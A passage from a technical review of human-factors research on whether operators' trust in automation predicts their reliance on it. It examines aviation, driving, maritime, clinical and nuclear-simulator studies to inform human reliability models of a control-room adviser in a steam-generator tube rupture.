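Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested this premise in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a study for the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Seventeen Army aviators, with an average of about 2,200 flight hours, each completed four five-minute trials on a computer simulation of cockpit work. They had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications, and automation could take over any of these four subtasks. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two.

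Aviators could switch the automation on unprompted, which Ranes and colleagues call delegation. They could also switch it on in response to a prompt that appeared when performance dropped, which counted as compliance. The software recorded both, along with the share of time the automation was on. Before the trials, aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they completed a 12-item checklist about their trust in this system. They also rated their workload several times during each trial.

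Neither trust measure predicted any of the three behaviours. The reported p-values for delegation and compliance ranged from 0.39 to 0.99, above the usual 0.05 threshold for evidence of a link.

Delegation depended much more on the subtask. Across four trials each, the 17 aviators had 68 chances to delegate each subtask. They delegated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. Workload predicted compliance, with an average rating of 20.8 where aviators followed a prompt and 15.9 where they did not.

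Aviators used the automation about as much at 70 per cent reliability as at 90. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels seemed good enough. This result is awkward for trust models because it doesn't depend on a questionnaire. But Ranes and colleagues do not report whether reliability affected the trust ratings, so the aviators may not have noticed the difference in five minutes.

The study is also too small to rule out a modest effect of trust. With 17 people, a true correlation of 0.15 would reach statistical significance about 9 per cent of the time, and a correlation of 0.5 would do so only about half the time. Repeated trials raise these chances somewhat for the checklist, but the aviators filled it in after the behaviour it was supposed to predict. They also handed over whole tasks, which is a different decision from accepting a recommendation.

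### A weak average correlation

Larger samples also point to a weak link. For a Colorado State University dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected 25 published correlations between people's trust ratings and their reliance. The average was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in reliance. Later passages of the dissertation give the average as 0.13 and 0.11. Patton and Wickens (2024) likewise conclude in *The relationship of trust and dependence* that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

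The correlations between trust and reliance ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Much of that spread is probably chance, since the 0.71 came from six people, but some of it looks real. In one pair of results with 360 participants each, the correlation was 0.30 when the automation did less of the work and 0.09 when it did more. That is mildly encouraging for a model of trust in an automated adviser, which does less of the work because it only recommends.

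If the correlation were 0.15, trust would barely affect the earlier calculation for recommendations 4 and 5. That calculation used acceptance probabilities of 0.40 for trusting operators and 0.05 for sceptical ones, which imply a correlation of 0.42 between trust and a single decision. If the average acceptance probability stays at 0.225 but the correlation is 0.15, the two groups accept with probabilities of about 0.29 and 0.16. The probability of following both recommendations then falls from 0.081 to 0.055, barely above the 0.051 for independent decisions.

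Questionnaires measure trust imperfectly, so the true correlation between trust and reliance is probably somewhat higher. Operators may also differ in other ways, such as in self-confidence, and those differences would still make the two decisions correlated. A model that varied only trust would leave out those differences.

### Better advisers get more of both

The link between trust and reliance looks stronger when researchers compare conditions instead of people. Patton found that the two tended to rise and fall together in experiments that varied an aid's reliability.

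Schuler's (2024) University of Michigan dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, used a meta-analysis of 22 studies to measure how reliance changes with an aid's accuracy. In all of the studies, people did one task by hand while an automated aid raised alarms for another. They could follow the aid blindly, ignore it or check the underlying information first. When the share of correct alarms rose by 20 percentage points, people acted on alarms without checking about 15 points more often. When the share of correct silences rose by the same amount, they accepted silence without checking about 18 points more often. Checking became the less common response once accuracy passed roughly 70 per cent for alarms and 60 per cent for silence, though only a few of the studies measured checking.

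On these figures, the aviators should have responded to the difference between 70 and 90 per cent reliability. Short trials and a small sample may explain why they did not. Schuler's meta-analysis contains no trust ratings and relates reliability directly to reliance. An analyst could do the same by letting the adviser's record change the acceptance probability without using a trust score.

A trust score is worth including in a model only if trust explains some of the effect of an aid's reliability on how people use it. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, tested this in a simulated drone collision-avoidance task. Trust was lower with an aid that was 70 per cent reliable than with a perfect one. Lower trust statistically accounted for part of the fall in people's agreement with warnings, but not for changes in how often they stayed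 passive when no warning came. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust plays this role only when the operator faces an obvious choice and depending on the aid carries a risk. An accident in a control room would normally involve such a risk, but the choice is obvious only if the operator notices that there is a decision to make.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports much higher correlations, from 0.80 to 0.95, between trust and how often users switched to an AI's answer. The timing is good, because users rated their trust at the end of the previous interaction, before they made the decision. But the correlations are between trust levels and the average behaviour at each level, and averaging removes most of the variation in individual decisions. Suppose acceptance rises steadily from 40 per cent at a trust rating of 0 to 60 per cent at a rating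 of 10. The averages for the eleven ratings lie on a straight line, so the correlation between rating and average acceptance is 1. If the ratings are evenly spread, the correlation between one person's rating and one decision is only 0.13. A correlation of 0.95 calculated from averages and Patton's 0.15 calculated from individuals could therefore describe much the same behaviour.

Trust had a modest effect on reliance where researchers analysed individual decisions. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants made a decision, discussed it with a conversational AI and decided again. Trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance with a standardised effect of 0.21 after allowing for the first decision. The other kinds of trust measured had no significant effect.

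### Self-confidence does more of the work

Patton also ran three experiments on Gao and Lee's idea that people weigh trust against self-confidence.

In the first, 150 students matched package barcodes while watching trucks fill up, and had three seconds to dispatch each truck once it was full. An automated alert for full trucks was right on 13 of 15 trials. After trying the task with and without the alert, students chose whether to have it on for the next block. A harder barcode task lowered their accuracy from 93 to 81 per cent but didn't significantly change their self-confidence or how many chose the alert. Students who never chose the alert had much more self-confidence than trust, and the gap was smallest among those who chose it both times.

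The second experiment asked 50 people to find one hostile ship among 5 to 20 others by watching how it moved. An aid highlighted suspects. Use of the aid did not differ significantly across all four difficulty levels, but in a direct comparison of the extremes, use was 52 per cent with 5 ships and 63 per cent with 20. The aid was less accurate with more ships, highlighting the right one in 89 per cent of trials with 5 ships and 62 per cent with 20. People therefore relied on it slightly more when it deserved less trust, presumably because they were struggling. How often they chose the aid was unrelated to how well they did without it.

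In the third, Patton tried to change how difficult 15 ships seemed by first showing 86 participants either 2 ships or 28. This failed because both groups found 15 ships about equally difficult. Comparing 2, 15 and 28 ships was more informative.

| Ships | Trials in which people chose the aid | Average trust | Average self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 15 | 78% | 3.2–3.3 | 2.3–2.4 |
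| 28 | 83% | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Use of the automated advice rose sharply between 2 and 15 ships. Self-confidence also changed, but trust hardly did. Across all the trials, use had a correlation of 0.12 with trust, −0.28 with self-confidence and 0.32 with trust minus self-confidence. Even this difference explained only about a tenth of the variation in use.

When Patton put the influences into one regression, the number of ships and self-confidence predicted use, but trust and perceived workload did not. The dissertation's abstract nevertheless names perceived workload as an influence. The aviators' own workload ratings did predict compliance, so the two studies' results conflict on whether perceived workload matters or only the amount of work. The amount of work would be easier to simulate, because software can count alarms and tasks without modelling how the operator feels about them.

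As in the aviator study, participants rated trust and self-confidence after making their choices, so someone who did well with the aid may have raised their trust rating afterward. Patton also studied aids that people could switch off, whereas a control-room adviser might always be on. The dissertation cites an experiment with an aid that was always present, in which trust influenced reliance and self-confidence did not. The exact balance Patton found between the effects of trust and self-confidence on reliance may therefore not hold in a control room.

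### Warnings, silence and questionnaires

Researchers who study alarms distinguish agreeing with a warning from staying passive when none comes. False alarms mainly discourage agreement, and missed alarms mainly discourage passivity. The distinction also applies to the tube rupture, where recommendation 4 tells the operator to stop something, which requires a deliberate act, while the operator can follow recommendation 5, to keep the injection running, by doing nothing. If Jackson and colleagues' result carries over, trust should matter more for recommendation 4.

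Patton's list of correlations gives less support to this. The averages below weight each correlation by its number of participants.

| Behaviour | Correlations | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with automation's warnings | 10 | 0.16 | −0.22 to 0.45 |
| Staying passive without a warning | 9 | 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| Choosing to use automation | 6 | 0.04 | −0.23 to 0.71 |

The first two averages are almost the same. If anything, the link is more consistent for staying passive, where all nine correlations are positive. The last row is based on only 89 participants. The type of behaviour therefore does little to explain why some studies find a link and others do not.

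The choice of questionnaire probably explains more. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, found that the checklist the aviators completed and another established trust scale measure different things. Other scales include questions that are close to being about reliance itself. The "subjective reliance" questionnaire in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes whether people would feel comfortable acting on the system's information. A scale like this should predict behaviour better than one about honesty or good intentions, but partly because people are forecasting their own behaviour when they answer it.

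Trust fairly reliably predicts how much people say they will use or rely on automation. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, combined 40 studies and found that trust and attitudes predicted the intention to use AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item trust scale that predicted the intention to rely on AI. In the grocery-robot experiment, Mangalindan and colleagues found that students' ratings of their own reliance rose steadily with their trust ratings. None of these results is about what people did. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of experiments on AI advice, found that a fall in reported trust did not consistently lead to a matching fall in reliance.

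Inferring trust from behaviour avoids the gap between what people say and what they do, but its success in predicting reliance is partly circular. A better behavioural test is whether trust affects checking, which comes before the decision. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust ratings and how much people looked at the automation, twice the size of the link between trust and reliance. That average rests on three correlations, from samples of 35 and 6 people. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found something similar when 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim. Those who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the underlying documents. In the tube rupture, trust might therefore mainly affect whether the operator looks at the pressure gauge.

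### The cost of checking

A decision rule that Schuler describes helps to explain why trust matters in some studies and not in others. Let p be the operator's belief that the advice is right, L the difference in value between a good and a bad outcome, and c the cost of checking. If a check always reveals the truth, it is worthwhile when

c < (1 − p) × L.

Suppose p is 0.9 and L is 1, so that a check is worth 0.1. An operator who has time to spare, and values the time a check takes at 0.05, looks at the gauge. If other tasks pile up and that value rises to 0.15, the same operator accepts the advice unchecked without trusting it any more than before. If the value had stayed at 0.05, the operator would have skipped the check only if greater trust had raised p above 0.95.

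Under this rule, differences in trust affect behaviour only when some operators fall on each side of the threshold. Almost everyone checks when checking takes very little time or effort, and almost nobody does when it takes a great deal. Two studies could therefore find different correlations between trust and reliance because one gave participants more to do. This is a plausible explanation for the conflicting results, but testing it would take an experiment that varied workload and the adviser's record separately.

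Convenience may also affect reliance outside control rooms. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because social barriers made the experts harder to approach.

A dynamic model should therefore account for workload before trust. HUNTER already tracks time and stress, and IDAC includes task load, self-confidence and confidence in performance. In either model, a modeller could make the probability of checking the advice fall as workload rises. This would require fewer additions than a trust score, and the aviator study and Patton's third experiment both support an effect of workload or task load on reliance.

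A model that leaves out workload could even predict the wrong direction of change in reliance. In the trust extension sketched for HUNTER, blaming the adviser for the first error cut the chance of accepting the next recommendation unchecked from 0.32 to 0.16. But the operator now has more to do and less time. If the extra workload doubled the odds of accepting unchecked, the probability would rise from 0.16 to 0.28, and most of the reduction would disappear. If it tripled the odds, the probability would be 0.36, higher than before the operator lost trust. Falling self-confidence in a worsening accident would also make unchecked acceptance more likely.

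Habit may also predict reliance. Patton cites evidence that people offered several levels of automation tend to pick one and stay with it, and in Gao and Lee's model the threshold for switching mattered far more than the inertia of trust. A simple model could make each decision depend on the previous one, the current workload and the operator's self-confidence. Researchers could then add a trust score and test whether it improved predictions for operators whose data had not been used to fit the model. If it didn't, leaving trust out would make the simulation easier to build and defend.

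## Does trust change enough during one event?

Even if trust affects reliance, a simulation needs to update trust only if it changes during the accident. Operators form a level of trust over months or years of routine use, and may revise it in the minutes or hours before the plant is safe. A worksheet user can account for the trust operators already have by choosing a good starting score, but capturing changes during the event may require a dynamic model. IDAC excludes slow learning because the accidents it models last a few hours at most, whereas the operator drift that worries Skogstad and colleagues takes far longer than any accident.

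The trust extension sketched for HUNTER, in which the chance of accepting advice unchecked is half the operator's trust, can separate the two contributions.

| Trust when the event begins | Chance of accepting recommendation 4 unchecked, if trust stays fixed | The same, if recommendations 1 to 3 raise trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

A crew's initial trust matters more than anything the adviser does in its first three recommendations. Updating trust during the event makes a real difference for a distrustful crew but almost none for a trusting one, which is more likely to accept the wrong advice.

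### Fifty drivers and four failures

Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, measured how much trust changed during a single session. They recruited 72 volunteers for a driving simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and three screens. After discarding invalid runs, such as those in which the simulation broke down, they analysed 50 participants aged 19 to 39.

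Each visit lasted about 90 minutes. After a questionnaire and some training, every participant went through four scenarios of roughly five minutes, in varying order. The car drove itself behind another vehicle at a safe distance. Between two and four minutes in, it began to tailgate, and the participant had to notice and take over. In two scenarios, a message to brake appeared when a collision was less than five seconds away, while the other two had no message. Each pair had one scenario in light traffic and one in heavy traffic.

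After each run, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the system, how much they agreed with its decisions and how trustworthy it seemed. The average of the three ratings, which Correa-Jullian and colleagues call perceived trust, was 4.66 with warnings and 3.90 without. Heavy traffic lowered this average from 4.96 to 4.35 when there was a warning. It made no difference when there was no warning, although Correa-Jullian and colleagues single out silent failures in heavy traffic as especially damaging.

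The questionnaires from before and after the session show a larger change. The share of participants who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74 to 28 per cent, and the share who thought automation was safer than manual driving fell from 58 to 24 per cent. Responses to ten of the twelve statements changed significantly, though the reported effect size was zero for two of those ten. General preferences for manual control changed less than opinions of what the automation could do.

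So trust can fall a long way in an hour and a half. It would probably fall less in a control room, because these drivers had known the car for only a few minutes and then saw it fail in every test run. No comparison group completed four uneventful drives, so some of the change may come from the simulator itself. The published results compare the four conditions but don't trace trust from the first run to the fourth, and a simulation would have to reproduce that curve.

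The results do not yet link trust to takeover performance either. Correa-Jullian and colleagues plan to combine the ratings with reaction times, crashes and hard braking in a Bayesian belief network. Until they do, nobody can convert the drop in ratings from 4.66 to 3.90 into a change in the human error probability. The drop might even lower that probability, if a wary driver watches the road more closely.

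Two other studies found similarly quick revisions. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers rated their trust in AI at 3.9 out of 5 before seeing its output, 3.0 while working with it and 3.2 at the end. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), researchers influenced participants' view of the risks before a simulated automated drive. This affected trust at first, but had no significant direct effect after participants saw the car perform well or badly. A starting trust score measured before anyone has used the adviser is therefore likely to be out of date almost immediately.

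### Trust during an encounter at sea

Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation*, followed trust through the stages of one event, which is closer to the tube rupture. Their 26 participants, with varying maritime experience, watched a simulated autonomous ship avoid a vessel approaching from the right. Trust grew gradually during routine navigation, fell sharply while the ship chose and carried out its manoeuvre, and partly recovered at the end. Very early or last-moment manoeuvres lowered trust, while well-timed ones that followed the maritime rules raised it.

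Participants could watch but not take control. Safety was one of the five aspects of trust they rated, so part of the fall may reflect the danger of the situation rather than a lower opinion of the ship. Trust ratings during a tube rupture would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

*Trust in Automation (TiA)* (Poornikoo, Gyldensten and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulation of trust for people who supervise autonomous ships. Poornikoo's thesis, *Modeling Perspective on Human-Automation Interaction (HAI)* (2024), describes the intended setting, a control centre on shore where one operator watches several vessels at once. The simulation uses system dynamics, a method that represents a system as quantities linked by feedback loops. Simulated trust can build up, deteriorate and recover, and the outcome depends heavily on initial trust and on whether the automation performs as the operator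 expects. Early faults reduce trust more than later faults of the same size.

Poornikoo and colleagues also tested a segment of the model with 30 people. After a malfunction, trust and perceived reliability fell significantly, and participants' monitoring changed. These results support the unsurprising part of the model, but the finding about early and late faults comes from the simulation. It follows from the model's equations and still needs to be tested with people.

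Such a test would be useful because the learning rules described earlier predict different results. If trust starts at 0.80, with the same weights and learning rate as before, a failure on the first recommendation lowers trust by 0.185 in the Beta model, while a failure on the fourth, after three successes, lowers it by 0.159. Under the delta rule, the drops are 0.184 and 0.209, because the operator has more trust to lose by the fourth recommendation.

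The limited evidence from people leans towards the Beta model. A 2025 doctoral thesis from Eindhoven, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, includes an experiment on early and late AI errors in a series of legal decisions and a delivery-planning study with four sessions over two weeks. It concludes that some initial experiences anchor people's behaviour, and that participants tolerated an AI system's errors more as they became familiar with it. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites earlier research in which operators with long experience of robots changed their trust less after each outcome. If control-room crews are similar, a crew that has used the adviser for years will revise its trust only slightly during an accident, so its trust will depend mostly on the starting score.

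### Errors that come to light too late

Bad advice can lower trust only if the operator finds out it was bad. Drivers got this feedback from the tailgating car within seconds, but operators at a nuclear plant may wait much longer for it.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes the assumption explicit. It describes three ways behaviour may change as people keep using an algorithm: developing automation bias and deferring to it too readily, developing alert fatigue and no longer paying attention, or learning to rely on it about as much as is warranted. In the model of this third process, reliance falls each time a recommendation is wrong. Reliance can change this way only where people get rapid, observable feedback and can judge one recommendation before deciding on the next.

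Recommendation 4 may not meet this condition, because the level in generator B was already rising before the crew followed the advice. The crew needs time to see that the level has not steadied, and more time to connect this with the advice.

To see how much the delay matters, suppose that crews discover the error at a constant rate, on average 20 minutes after it occurs. The share who have discovered it after t minutes is then 1 − e^(−t/20). The table combines this share with the HUNTER extension's earlier figures for recommendation 5, which are 0.16 for an operator who blames the adviser and 0.34 for one who suspects nothing.

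| Time between recommendations 4 and 5 | Crews that have discovered the error | Average chance of accepting recommendation 5 unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 22% | 0.30 |
| 20 minutes | 63% | 0.23 |
| 60 minutes | 95% | 0.17 |

Recommendation 4's figure of 0.32 would be almost right for recommendation 5 if recommendation 5 came five minutes later, but nearly twice the correct value if it came an hour later. Crews are also split in a way the average doesn't show. After five minutes, most trust the adviser slightly more than they did before its mistake.

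Whether trust changes enough during one event depends on when the evidence appears relative to the next decision. A plant simulator can supply much of this timing information without any theory of trust, by showing how soon the level in B would look wrong to someone watching it. If the evidence appears after the last decision, the crew's trust will still fall, but too late to affect decisions in this event, so the loss belongs in the starting score for the next one.

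Operators who cannot see an outcome may judge advice by whether it agrees with their own view. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely. Half said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their interpretation, and 3 per cent said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. This habit would protect a crew from bad advice if they had read the pressure gauges correctly. It would do harm if one faulty sensor misled both the crew and the adviser, because the crew would take the agreement as confirmation.

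People without a view of their own may defer to the advice. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), software developers tended to trust AI agents when they worked with unfamiliar technology and could not judge the result. Operators practise tube ruptures, so they should have a view of recommendation 4. But in a combination of faults that no training session had covered, they might be in much the same position as the developers.

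### An adviser that almost never fails

A very reliable adviser also gives operators little opportunity, before the accident, to learn what its mistakes look like. Suppose it is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an operator receives 250 a year. After two years, the chance that the operator has never seen it fail is 0.999^500, or 61 per cent. If it were wrong once in 100, the chance would be below 1 per cent.

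Even a perfect record of 500 successes is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, and that limit applies only to the conditions in which the operator observed them. If the adviser does badly when sensors fail during an accident, two years of routine advice may contain no evidence of it. The operator's trust can therefore be accurate for routine work but far too high for recommendations 4 and 5.

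The starting score is easier to choose when operators have all seen nearly the same flawless record, because their trust should differ less than if each had seen a few different failures. Some differences due to temperament will remain. However, the drop in trust after the first visible failure is harder to predict, because the predictions of the Beta model and the delta rule differ most after a long run of successes. To choose between them for this case, researchers would need an experiment with hundreds of successes before the first failure.

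Better feedback in routine work would help a little. *The Confidence Equation*, a Journal of Management Studies summary of research on how people learn to trust AI, recommends showing employees their own predictions next to the AI's and the actual outcomes, so that they learn when to override it. A plant could do this for routine advice, but the comparison would contain few errors and no accidents, so crews would have to experience the adviser's worst failures in a training simulator. The summary also reports that full-time employees still anchored on earlier impressions, so a few training sessions might not undo years of good experience.

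### Professionals over weeks and years

Field studies give some idea of how the starting level of trust forms. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, followed 106 clinicians in 15 Nairobi clinics for eleven weeks. A language model reviewed the clinicians' notes during each visit and raised a red alert if it detected a serious problem. Clinicians had to acknowledge the alert but could leave their decision unchanged. For comparison, the model also ran for about half of the clinicians without showing them its output.

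At first, 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. The share later fell to 20 per cent among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40 per cent among the rest. The study did not track trust, so it cannot show whether growing trust contributed to the fall. In the meantime, the clinics had made the tool faster, because its replies often came too late to use, and adjusted it to raise fewer unhelpful alerts. They had also coached clinicians individually and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

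Korom and colleagues show that reliance on an adviser can change greatly within weeks, partly for reasons that have little to do with its track record. An analyst who scored the clinicians in the first month would have badly underestimated how often they acted on advice in the third.

Trust can also keep developing for years. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) draws on interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. They came to trust it although they could list its flaws. Frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted that trust because the experts found the system harder to understand and control. They also protected their colleagues' well-being by overriding decisions they knew were correct, another case in which trust did not determine what people did.

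Uneven performance also limited trust in an AI tool at a Brisbane hospital. For *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) conducted 43 interviews at three stages, from the year before the tool arrived to the year after. Poor communication and uncertainty about legal responsibility limited trust too, though some clinicians came to use the tool as a second check. Few people took part at more than one stage, so the interviews tell us more about the department as a whole than about how any one person's trust changed.

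Usage data cover far more people but do not measure trust directly. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to intervening when something goes wrong. Some of the difference may come from selection, since people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

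A control-room crew that made the same change would be at more risk from recommendation 4. A programmer who intervenes afterwards can undo a bad edit, but the water that has leaked into generator B stays there while the crew works out what went wrong. A starting score that measures only trust would not show how the crew was supervising the automation, so the analyst would have to observe that separately.

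None of these studies followed the same professionals through months of routine use and then a serious failure of the adviser. For a crew with long experience and only a few minutes between decisions, the analyst can reasonably measure trust and checking habits in the simulator, use the results as fixed inputs, and measure again after each major software update.

A crew would bring some trust even to a newly installed adviser, because trust carries over from similar systems. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025), crews' experience with ordinary autopilots probably raised their trust in a new autonomous system before they first flew with it, and that trust then grew during the flight. But trust carried over from other systems has little evidence behind it, and the drivers and radiographers revised theirs within a single session. A fixed starting score would therefore be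 least reliable for an accident that happens in the adviser's first months and is slow enough for the crew to see the results of each recommendation.

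## How far the models have been checked against people

Most of the acceptance probabilities in the tube-rupture example are invented. Real ones would also need to be checked against what operators do. Engineers have checked the predictions of worksheet methods against people more thoroughly than those of any other approach, but those checks did not include an automated adviser in the control room.

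### Thirteen teams and fourteen crews

The International HRA Empirical Study was a blind test. Thirteen teams of analysts received the same description of the scenarios, procedures and crews, then predicted a human error probability (HEP) for each task. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analysed their performance did not know the predictions. Each crew had three licensed operators (Dang, Bye and colleagues, *An Empirical Study of HRA Methods*). The table gives some of the results from the NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study*.

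| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Respond to a leaking relief valve within five minutes, with an indicator wrongly showing it closed | 7 of 7 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry, with two of three level readings false | 7 of 10 |
| Identify and isolate the ruptured generator, harder version | 7 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure, harder version | 2 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure, basic version | 1 of 14 |
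| Identify and isolate the ruptured generator, basic version | 1 of 14 |
| Respond to the leaking relief valve, with the indicator correctly showing it open | 0 of 7 |
| Stop the emergency injection | 0 of 14 |

All fourteen crews isolated the generator in the basic version, but one exceeded the time limit and so counts as a failure.

Recommendations 4 and 5 concern two of these tasks. In the harder version, seven crews stopped lowering the pressure before it fell below that of the ruptured generator, which is the mistake recommendation 4 encourages. The pressure difference was more than 2 bar in only three cases. Every crew stopped the injection, so none made the mistake in recommendation 5. An experiment on wrong advice would therefore need a comparison group without an adviser, to show how many crews would make the mistake anyway.

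The relief valve results come closest to a test of wrong advice. If the indicator had made no difference, the chance of all seven failures falling in the group with the false reading would have been 1 in 3,432. But those crews had little reason to doubt the indicator, and clearer signs of the leak appeared only after the five minutes had passed, whereas an operator considering recommendation 4 has a working pressure gauge that contradicts it.

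The analysts' predictions generally rose with the difficulty of the task. Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each task, they differed by up to a factor of 100 in the tube rupture and about 10 in the cooling scenarios. Many teams underestimated the hardest tasks. One team gave an HEP of 0.025 for the relief valve task that all seven crews failed, because it assumed that a crew in the right procedure had nothing left to diagnose. No method consistently overestimated or underestimated HEPs, so an analyst cannot treat a worksheet's HEP as a safe upper limit just because the method is considered conservative.

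The easy tasks hardly tested the predictions. The NRC gives a 90 per cent range of 0.0001 to 0.13 for a task with no failures in 14 attempts, so predictions of 0.001 and 0.1 would both fall within it. Lois, Dang and colleagues note in *International HRA Empirical Study* (2009) that most methods would give about 0.001 for simple tasks. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an error rate is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The observed failure rates also cannot be used directly as HEPs in a PRA, because several tasks had stricter success criteria than a PRA would normally use (*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, 2016).

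### When analysts use the same worksheet

Only one method in the international study had more than one team, so a poor prediction could have come from the method or the analysts. A later US study separated the two by assigning most methods to at least two teams. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes how nine teams predicted the performance of four crews, each with five licensed operators, in an American plant's training simulator. The analysts could also visit the plant and interview its trainers.

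All four crews failed the hardest task, protecting the reactor coolant pump seals after a loss of cooling water. Three of the four failed to control a tube rupture that followed a loss of feedwater, but all three crews observed in a simple tube rupture succeeded. Most teams ranked the tasks in roughly the right order, but many underestimated the difficulty of the hardest one.

Teams using the same method usually came within a factor of ten of each other. SPAR-H gave less consistent results than the other methods, but only two teams used it, so this is weak evidence against the method itself. All nine teams agreed that the simple tube rupture was the easiest task, yet their HEPs for it differed by a factor of about 1,000. Liao and colleagues suggest that analysts do not agree on a baseline HEP for good conditions. The teams also disagreed about which PSFs applied and whether the crew would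 recover from an error.

These disagreements are large compared with the effect of trust. In the earlier example, allowing for lasting differences in trust raised the probability of accepting both wrong recommendations from 0.051 to 0.081, a factor of 1.6. Having a second analyst fill in the same worksheet could easily change the result by more than that. Analysts would probably disagree even more about a task that includes an automated adviser, since SPAR-H has no obvious place to enter one.

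The US crews performed much like those in the international study, which used a simulator in Norway. Results from one country's simulator are therefore probably useful in another.

### Calibrating simulated operators

Much of the work on HUNTER has used measurements of people to set its inputs. Park, Boring and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Time Distributions for Task Primitives*, measured how long 20 students and 20 professional operators took over small actions in Rancor, the simplified reactor simulator. In the tube-rupture procedure, a physical action on the controls took students 11.9 seconds on average and professionals 7.2. Setting a value took students 9.8 seconds and professionals 5.3.

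Park and colleagues then tested whether any of thirteen standard statistical distributions described the times. Several fitted the times for physical actions. Several also fitted the times for setting a value, but each group had only ten of these, too few to rule out many distributions. None fitted the times for looking for information or reading it, possibly because participants learned the display over six scenarios in one sitting. This is a problem for a model of trust because an operator who doubts the adviser has to look for a gauge and read it. If the simulation gets that time wrong, its estimate of how often a busy operator has time to check will be wrong too.

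Idaho National Laboratory's *Use of Time Distributions to Predict Operator Procedure Performance* describes further work of this kind, including estimates of how long operators' actions take in an extended loss of power. Earlier HUNTER projects collected simulator data to calibrate the model. Calibration makes the inputs more realistic, but testing the model's predictions requires comparing them with the performance of people whose data were not used for calibration. In the best such test so far, HUNTER's times closely matched those of real crews in the basic tube rupture scenario, but the test did not cover errors.

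Coyne went further with ADS-IDAC, using performance data from real nuclear crews to calibrate, validate and update the model. Validation is strongest when it uses different crews from those used for calibration.

The international study could have provided a direct comparison between simulation models and worksheets. Lois and colleagues report that three groups used its scenarios or data in simulation models (IDAC, MicroSaint and QUEST-HP). But the organisers did not analyse the simulation results or compare them with the crews' performance.

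A good comparison must also examine how crews succeeded or failed. Three of the ten crews in the harder cooling scenario started emergency cooling in time. One worked out that the level readings were false, helped by a slow response that had left more water in the generators. The other two had unintentionally raised the reactor's pressure, which met a different criterion for starting the cooling. A simulation in which three crews in ten recognised the false readings would match the success rate but not how the crews succeeded, and would probably mispredict the effect of a better display.

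### Predicting new people

The equations for trust have been compared with more human data, but much of it comes from the people used to fit the models. Gao and Lee's model, for example, describes well the same experiment they fitted it to. Guo and Yang ran a harder test by predicting trust ratings they had not used for fitting, and Xu did the same for later driving sessions. Both used earlier data from each person. This approach suits a robot that can collect data on its supervisor, but an analyst preparing a PRA has to predict operators whose reactions to the adviser nobody has recorded.

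In the earlier example, half the operators accept wrong advice with probability 0.40 and half with probability 0.05. A model that is given the operator's type has an average squared error of 0.144 per decision. For a new operator, whose type is unknown, the best prediction is the average probability, 0.225, and the error rises to 0.174, no better than a worksheet's. The trust model can predict new operators better than the worksheet only if the test includes at least two decisions by the same person.

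Mangalindan and colleagues recruited new people to test their grocery robot. Its better scores are evidence that the model was useful for choosing the robot's actions, but an analyst would need to know how accurately the model predicted each student's decisions.

### Twenty-four million decisions without participants

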